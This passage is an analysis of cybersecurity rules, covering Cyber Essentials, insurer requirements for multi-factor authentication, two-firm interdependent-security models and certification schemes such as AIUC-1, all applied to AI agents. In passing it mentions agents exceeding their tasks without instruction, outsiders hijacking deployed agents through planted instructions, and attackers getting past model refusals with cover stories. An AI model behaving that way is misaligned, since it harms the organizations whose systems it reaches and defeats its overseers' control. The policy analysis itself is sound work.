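Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, requires firewalls, secure settings, timely security updates, limits on users' access and protection against malware. Applicants for the basic certificate answer a questionnaire, which a certification body reviews. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests their systems. Both certificates expire after a year. The scheme is voluntary, although some government departments and large companies won't give certain contracts to suppliers without a certificate.

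The UK government published the official evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), on the scheme's tenth anniversary. According to the summary in the government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*, the controls protect organizations of all sizes, including larger ones that already follow other standards. In a speech that day, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said certified organizations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones. In a 2026 campaign, the government presented the same figure as proof that the scheme works.

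An earlier figure of 80% came from comparing certified and uncertified organizations that had the same insurance policy, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). Comparing holders of the same policy removes differences in what the insurance covers, but not differences between the organizations. Those that seek certification may already have a competent technician, up-to-date computers and a manager who cares about security.

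A hypothetical example shows how much the mix of careful and careless firms could matter. Suppose that certification has no effect, and that each year 2% of careful firms and 10% of careless ones make a claim. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of uncertified firms are, then 2.8% of certified firms and 8.4% of uncertified firms will claim. Certified firms would be 67% less likely to claim simply because a larger share of them are careful.

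Selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the five controls address weaknesses that attackers use, as they did in the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026. But the insurance data can't show how much of the 92% is due to the scheme. CyberSmart notes that certification often comes with free insurance, which could also account for some of the difference. An organization that didn't seek cover may be less likely to claim than one that bought a policy because it expected trouble.

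The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports that one of the UK's largest wealth managers asked more than 2,800 independent partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and that security incidents fell by about 80%. Self-selection is less of a problem here because the partners didn't all decide for themselves to seek certification. But there was no comparison group, so some of the fall could have come from other security measures introduced at the same time, or from an unusually bad period beforehand.

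Too few organizations have joined Cyber Essentials for it to have had much effect on the national total of intrusions. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organizations held a certificate in February 2024, out of more than 5 million eligible. If attackers chose their targets evenly, total intrusions would have fallen by less than 1% even if certification stopped every attack on those organizations. Participation has since grown, and the UK government counted 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates issued in the year to June 2025.

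### Insurers and multi-factor authentication

Insurers reached many more firms with a single requirement and no new law. In Insurance Insider US's *RPS*, the insurance broker Risk Placement Services reported that nearly all cyber insurers had begun to require multi-factor authentication within a year, as ransomware claims soared. A vice president of the broker said in Information Age's *Ransomware threatens cyberinsurers* that the speed of the change had caught many companies unprepared. By 2024, multi-factor authentication was often a condition of buying a policy, according to *Cyber Insurance and Cyber Defenses 2024* by Sophos, which sells security software.

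An insurer enforces the requirement by asking detailed questions on its application form and refusing applicants whose answers are poor. It can ask again at each renewal. JD Supra's *Increased Ransomware Claims Have Led to Increased Underwriting Scrutiny* says that underwriters commonly treat firms with weak security as uninsurable. The main weakness is that the insurer often relies on the applicant's word and may not discover a false answer until it investigates a claim.

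Insurers' claims records are a poor guide to whether requiring multi-factor authentication worked. Insurers raised premiums and turned away the riskiest firms during the same period, so claims could have fallen even if the requirement had stopped no attacks. Criminals can still attack the rejected firms, but those attacks no longer appear in the records. A fair test would follow every applicant, including those without insurance.

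### Short lists, easy checks and repeated enforcement

The rules with favourable results mostly require a few specific things. A long list is harder to keep up. If a firm has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement at any given time, independently of the others, it will meet all five on a short list 77% of the time but all 12 on a longer list only 54% of the time. This exaggerates the difference, because a firm that neglects one requirement often neglects others. Still, in nearly every year listed above, most of the companies in Verizon's studies failed to keep up the whole card standard.

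Rules also seem to work better when compliance is easy to check. A regulator can easily tell whether a notice arrived before a fixed deadline, and Kesari found a larger reduction for deadlines than for a right to sue, which requires victims to prove their losses in court. Multi-factor authentication is also easy to check, because an assessor can try to log in with only a password. It's much harder to judge whether a company tests its security well enough.

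A rule can be too simple, though. Many states exempted encrypted data from their notification laws without saying what should happen if a thief also stole the encryption key. Closing that loophole was associated with the largest reduction in Kesari's study. A short list of rules therefore needs regular revision, or companies can comply with its wording and still leave people exposed.

The case for enforcing security rules throughout the year comes mainly from payment cards, where many companies passed an annual assessment and then failed an interim one. Cyber Essentials certificates also last a year, so certified firms could lapse in the same way. There are too few examples, and they differ in too many ways, to prove which feature made the rules work. The favourable figures for Cyber Essentials may partly reflect the kind of firm that applies. But lapses between annual checks would probably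 be a bigger problem for AI agents, which can gain new tools and permissions during a task.

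## Would the same rules for every firm reduce intrusions?

Requiring a few basic protections of every firm would probably prevent many intrusions. A long, detailed list of requirements would prevent fewer intrusions for the money spent. Economic research on why firms spend too little on security unless required to spend more helps identify which requirements are worth imposing.

### Why firms spend too little

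Much of the damage from a poorly secured system falls on people who had no say in how it was run. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests, and the people listed in a stolen customer database didn't choose the company's passwords. A firm that counts only its own losses will spend too little on security.

Firms with weak security also put careful firms at risk. Drift's customers could lose their Salesforce records no matter how well they protected their own machines, because the thieves had Drift's tokens. A firm that pays for good security also has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, and a rule that binds both removes the competitor's advantage.

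Customers could correct some of this by choosing safer products, but they often can't tell which ones are safer. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of 30 prominent agents, as of 31 December 2025. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a published safety report on the agent itself, rather than on the model it runs on.

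A developer that publishes nothing may still test thoroughly, and a large customer can ask for the results in private. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies offered substantive comments. Small customers have little more information than the researchers had. If they can't tell a careful vendor from a careless one, they won't pay extra for the careful one, which then has trouble recovering what it spent. A duty to publish test results would address this problem without requiring any particular protection.

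### A model with two firms

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models how weak firms affect careful ones, using airlines as its main example. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still load a bomb from a connecting flight. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta that reached the plane through two other airports.

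Firms that connect their computers have a similar problem. In an invented example, Maya's company and a supplier let their agents use each other's ordering systems. Protection costs each firm *c* = $180,000 a year. An unprotected firm has a probability *p* = 0.2 of a direct breach and *q* = 0.2 of passing a breach on to its partner. A breach costs its victim *L* = $1 million, and a firm can suffer that loss only once a year. Protection stops all direct breaches but none that come through the partner.

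If neither firm protects itself, each has an expected cost of

*pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* = $200,000 + 0.8 × $200,000 = $360,000.

The factor 1 − *p* is there because the partner's breach adds to the loss only if the firm hasn't already had its own breach. The table gives the expected cost to Maya's company first and to the supplier second.

| | Supplier protects itself | Supplier doesn't |
|---|---|---|
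| **Maya's company protects itself** | $180,000; $180,000 | $380,000; $200,000 |
| **Maya's company doesn't** | $200,000; $380,000 | $360,000; $360,000 |

If the supplier protects itself, Maya's company should too, because protection would lower its expected cost from $200,000 to $180,000. If the supplier doesn't, protection would raise the company's expected cost from $360,000 to $380,000, so the company goes without. The supplier faces the same choice. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one with both firms protected and one with neither. Economists call each a Nash equilibrium because neither firm gains by changing its decision alone. The firms can remain stuck without protection, at an expected cost of $360,000 each instead of $180,000.

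A rule that makes both firms protect themselves saves each of them $180,000. A fine of just over $20,000 for going unprotected would be enough, because protection would then be cheaper for each firm whatever its partner did.

Larger networks weaken the incentive further. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computers, one infected machine can infect all the others. A firm with *m* unprotected partners gains *pL*(1 − *q*)ᵐ from protecting itself. That is $160,000 with one such partner but about $21,000 with ten, because a breach will probably arrive from one of the ten anyway.

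### When a mandate wastes money

Changing the cost of protection changes what a mandate achieves.

| Cost of protection per firm | What happens without a rule | Effect of a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Below $160,000 | Both firms protect themselves | None, apart from the cost of enforcement |
| $160,000 to $200,000 | Each protects itself only if it expects the other to | Ensures the better outcome |
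| $200,000 to $360,000 | Neither protects itself | Both firms gain |
| Above $360,000 | Neither protects itself | Both firms lose |

A mandate is also wasteful when the risk is low. If both probabilities are 0.05 instead of 0.2, two unprotected firms each expect to lose $97,500. Making each spend $180,000 on protection would leave it $82,500 worse off.

The result also depends heavily on how well the protection works. If it only halved both probabilities, two protected firms would each pay $180,000 for it and still expect to lose $190,000 to breaches. The total of $370,000 per firm is $10,000 more than if neither had bought protection. Legislators should therefore want evidence that a control works before they require every firm to buy it. For many controls on agents, that evidence comes only from benchmarks or vendors.

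The model fits connected businesses better than it fits the laboratory incidents. Hugging Face could not make OpenAI's tests safer by improving its own security, so the two companies had nothing to coordinate. In such a situation, the developer has a financial reason to prevent the victim's loss only if it would have to pay for that loss. The case for regulating developers rests on harm to outsiders and would hold even if every other firm had excellent security.

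### Attackers don't follow rules

Critics of security rules point out that criminals will ignore them and can run open-weight models. This is a serious objection to relying on rules for model developers, because strict controls on commercial models may lead attackers to switch to open ones.

The objection applies much less to rules for the organizations that attackers target, because their defences work the same way whichever model the attacker uses. An agent running on an open-weight model still has to guess a password or find an exposed server, and most known campaigns succeeded through weaknesses of this kind.

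However, attackers can respond by moving to easier targets. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* compares several kinds of threat, including the "weakest link", where one poorly defended member endangers everyone, and the "weakest target", where attackers choose whoever is least protected. In the second case, one firm's better security may only send attackers to another firm, so rules that only some firms follow can achieve little.

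In the invented example from the start, agents increase attempts tenfold to 10,000, and 1% succeed, resulting in 100 intrusions. Suppose a rule cuts the success rate to 0.2% at firms that comply.

- If every firm complies, there are 20 intrusions.
- If 60% comply and attackers choose targets at random, there are 52.
- If 60% comply and attackers concentrate on the rest, there are still 100.

The last case is extreme because attackers don't know in advance which firms are weak, though agents let them find out easily. Even if every firm complied, there would be 20 intrusions, up from the original 10, so the total could rise even if the rule were worthwhile.

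### Shared products and shared flaws

If every firm must meet the same requirement, many may buy the same product to meet it, and one flaw could then expose them all. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made this argument about Microsoft Windows, which accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses. Spare computers don't help if they run the same software. The remedy is to use a variety of software, for the same reason that farmers plant more than one crop. A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in its antitrust case published the paper, but the argument doesn't depend on anyone's view of Microsoft.

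Agents already have much in common. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they examined relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, and 20 of the 30 supported the Model Context Protocol. Using several models adds less variety than one might expect, because the prompt injections that worked against Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition often worked against its rivals too.

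Suppose 100 firms each use a product with a 1% chance a year of a flaw that lets attackers in. If the products are all different and fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one firm is breached. If all the firms use the same product, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are. The average is one breached firm a year in both cases, but sharing a product makes it possible for one flaw to expose every firm. Attackers also have more reason to search for a flaw that lets them into 100 firms, although the vendor has more money to look for it first.

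A rule can specify what a control must do and let firms choose the product. For example, a law could require a check on every tool call without naming the software that performs it. Developers can also build some variety into a single product. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft planned to scramble parts of Windows Vista's code to make it harder for a worm to infect many machines in the same way. Neither measure removes the danger that one attack will work on many systems, which is a good reason not to require a single certified model or central identity service for all agents.

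### Old rules and empty checklists

Attackers can switch to a better model in a day, much faster than rules can change. The EU's cybersecurity standard for AI is still a draft and is already behind the research on agents. A rule that an agent must withstand a published set of injections may be out of date within months. A rule requiring least privilege stays useful longer, since least privilege has been sound advice for decades and doesn't depend on how the attacker gets in.

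Incident reports can help standards keep up with new attacks. In SC Media, the founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies agents, propose a shared system for describing what an agent was doing and which safeguards failed. If the same attack kept succeeding, the standards would then require a defence against it. They model the proposal on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which also collects near misses. AIUC would benefit from more demand for standards, but the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also ranked sharing incident information second among all AI security priorities.

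Uniform rules may also lead firms to work through a checklist and stop thinking. There are signs of this among companies that sell agents. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms mainly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security, and seldom publish tests of their agents. HubSpot's agent builder, for instance, has several compliance certificates. HubSpot also says an outside firm tried to break into the product, but HubSpot doesn't publish the method or results. A certificate for the company's general security is weak evidence of whether a planted instruction could hijack its agent.

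A checklist is sometimes better than judgement, though, as OpenAI's decision to let its test continue after the June alarm showed. The British bank Barings made a similar mistake before a trader's hidden losses of about £827 million ruined it in 1995. According to Observer, the bank's auditors had warned a year earlier that he controlled the records of his own trades, but managers didn't deal with the problem promptly. Fixed rules are most useful where people under pressure have reasons to carry on, while judgement is more useful for finding weaknesses that nobody has thought to list.

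### Small firms and powerful ones

Small firms often pay more for security relative to their size because they have fewer staff and systems to spread the cost over. Gekker and colleagues note that cost and limited capacity can delay firms from adopting existing fixes. Exempting small firms from the rules would ease this burden, but in the two-firm model it can harm others.

Suppose the original risks apply, and protection costs a large firm $100,000 and its small partner $250,000. Without a rule, the large firm protects itself and the small one doesn't. The small firm's expected cost is $200,000, and the large firm's is $300,000, most of it from breaches that arrive through its partner. If a rule makes both protect themselves, the small firm pays $50,000 more and the large one $200,000 less. The rule is worthwhile overall but unfair to the small firm. A $50,000 subsidy would fix that, which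 the large firm could afford to pay. Legislators could also put more of the duty on vendors, so that a small firm gets an agent that already has narrow permissions and its own credentials.

Large companies may also influence the rules to suit themselves. They can send staff to every meeting of a standards committee and may favour requirements they already meet or sell tools for. Excluding them would be a mistake, because they run many agents and have seen more of the failures. Standards bodies can limit their influence by publishing drafts and objections, funding places for small firms and victims, and requiring evidence that each control prevents attacks. They should be especially wary of any requirement that only one company's product can meet.

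### Identical controls, required outcomes and tiers

Legislators can require identical controls at every firm, such as giving each agent its own credential that expires within an hour. Firms then know exactly what to do, and an inspector can check it quickly. But an agent that books meeting rooms needs the same controls as one that pays invoices.

Rules can instead require an outcome, such as that an outsider's hidden instruction must not cause an agent to release customer data. Firms can then choose different methods, which reduces the risk of shared flaws, but outcomes are much harder to verify. In the two-firm example, an unprotected firm with a protected partner has a 20% chance of a breach each year, so it has about a 33% chance of going five years without one. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of good security, and inspectors would have to rely on skilled testing, which is expensive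 and never covers every attack.

A third approach is to make duties stricter as risk rises. Joshi and colleagues report that the World Economic Forum wants oversight to be proportional to an agent's autonomy. They also describe how this can go wrong in financial firms, where staff gradually relax the approvals an agent needs until, without anyone deciding to allow it, the agent has the powers of a high-risk system but the oversight of a cautious trial. Regulators could reduce the problem by tying each tier of duties to the agent's permissions, so that giving an agent access to payments automatically triggers stricter duties.

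The economics favours combining uniform rules with extra requirements for riskier agents. Separate credentials, multi-factor authentication and a way to switch an agent off are cheap enough to be worthwhile for almost any firm that uses agents, so uniform rules make sense for these measures. Continuous monitoring and regular attack tests cost much more, and a law should require them only where an agent could do serious damage. Outcome tests also fit best in those cases, because the potential losses justify paying skilled testers.

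### Which requirements work against which route

The five main kinds of requirement differ greatly in what they can do about each route to an intrusion.

| Requirement | An attacker directs an agent | An outsider hijacks a deployed agent | An agent exceeds its task uninstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent identity and least privilege** | Small effect: attackers won't register or restrict their own agents | Large effect: the hijacked agent has less access to misuse | Moderate effect: the agent starts with less access but may find other credentials or exploit a flaw |
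| **Containment by the developer** | Almost none: the attacker runs the agent outside the laboratory | Almost none: a deployed agent has to read outside material | Large effect in training and testing, small effect after release |
| **Safeguards in the model** | Moderate effect on commercial models, little on open-weight ones: attackers also get past refusals with cover stories | Moderate effect: training makes hijacking harder but not impossible | Moderate effect: they make attacks rarer, but laboratories switch some of them off for tests |
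| **Basic defences at every possible victim** | Large effect: most known attacks used weak passwords, exposed systems or old flaws | Small effect against injection, because the agent's access is genuine; larger against stolen tokens | Moderate effect: they remove easy ways in, but agents have also found new flaws |
| **Incident reporting** | Indirect effect: other targets can look for the same attack | Indirect effect: other deployers can test their agents against it | Indirect effect: outsiders can question a dangerous test, and victims can respond sooner |

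These ratings are judgements based on the cases and experiments described earlier, and nobody has measured the effects side by side. No requirement is rated as having a large effect on all three routes.

Basic defences are the best candidate for a rule that covers every firm, because any organization with a computer on the internet can become a victim. Identity controls and least privilege matter for every firm that deploys agents. Containment concerns the few companies that train and test the most capable models, and requiring it of a hospital or a shop would only add paperwork. A safeguard in the model also reaches all of its developer's customers at once, so legislators can get that benefit without imposing a duty on each customer.

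### Certification, purchasing power and safe harbours

Insurance can encourage firms to adopt the same protections without a government mandate. AIUC's standard for agents, AIUC-1, takes this approach. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass its audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. He considers regulation hard to get right and distrusts voluntary promises by AI companies.

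According to the auditing firm Schellman (2026), AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks and other difficult situations, repeats its tests every quarter and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects separate evidence for the audit. Quarterly tests are an improvement on the annual assessments of card businesses, many of which passed and then fell out of compliance. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company with an insurance policy based on the standard, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AIUC and the accountants' body AICPA announced a joint certification in October.

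AIUC has a conflict of interest, because it runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, and the companies it certifies are its customers. But it also has a reason to be strict, to the extent that it bears the losses on agents it has approved. More than 60 security chiefs at large companies helped to develop the standard. They brought practical expertise, but their involvement also exposes the standard to the objection about incumbents. The simulated tests cover security as well as other problems, such as false answers to customers, and neither AIUC nor its partners have published evidence that certified agents lead to fewer intrusions.

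Insurance can also fail for the reason the two-firm model illustrates. If neither firm has protection, a fair premium for each is $360,000. If Maya's company protects itself alone, its expected loss falls to $200,000, so its insurer can offer a discount of only $160,000, which is less than the $180,000 cost of protection. A single insurer for both firms could require both to buy protection. Competing insurers could do the same if they all demanded it, which is roughly what happened with multi-factor authentication. However, the model in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy (2017)* predicts that using insurers to guide firms' security spending is unlikely to coordinate the firms and may even reduce the total they spend.

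Large customers can put similar pressure on vendors by agreeing on common purchasing terms. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that a small group of firms can sometimes lead all the others to protect themselves. In its two-firm example, when protection costs between $160,000 and $200,000, once one firm commits to it, the other gains by following. Above $200,000, the other firm would rather save its money, so the buyer has to threaten to take its business elsewhere. PACT AI, launched in summer 2026, is a group of insurers, civil society groups and companies that use AI, working on independent verification. Its members include the US National Retail Federation and two health systems. Antitrust law limits what competing buyers may agree on, and according to the Observer article, the group's value will depend on whether members adopt common requirements and keep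 to them.

At a discussion covered by Harvard Gazette, Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official who now works in venture capital, proposed a legal safe harbour for software companies. A company would be liable for a bad outcome unless it had done the basics, such as using the latest secure version of an open-source component. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied that legislators would first have to define the liabilities and say which hardware and software would count as compliant, while the threats keep changing.

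The value of a safe harbour depends on the liability it protects against. In the two-firm example, a firm that had to pay for breaches at its partner as well as its own would face up to $400,000 in expected costs without protection, so it would spend $180,000 to avoid them. A firm that doesn't expect anyone to sue would gain nothing from a safe harbour. US law is unclear about who pays when an agent breaks into another company's systems, so a safe harbour would have little effect on its own and would work better alongside a liability law. Legislators would also need to update the list of steps regularly, because a firm that followed an outdated list would still escape liability, and its victims would have to cover their own losses.
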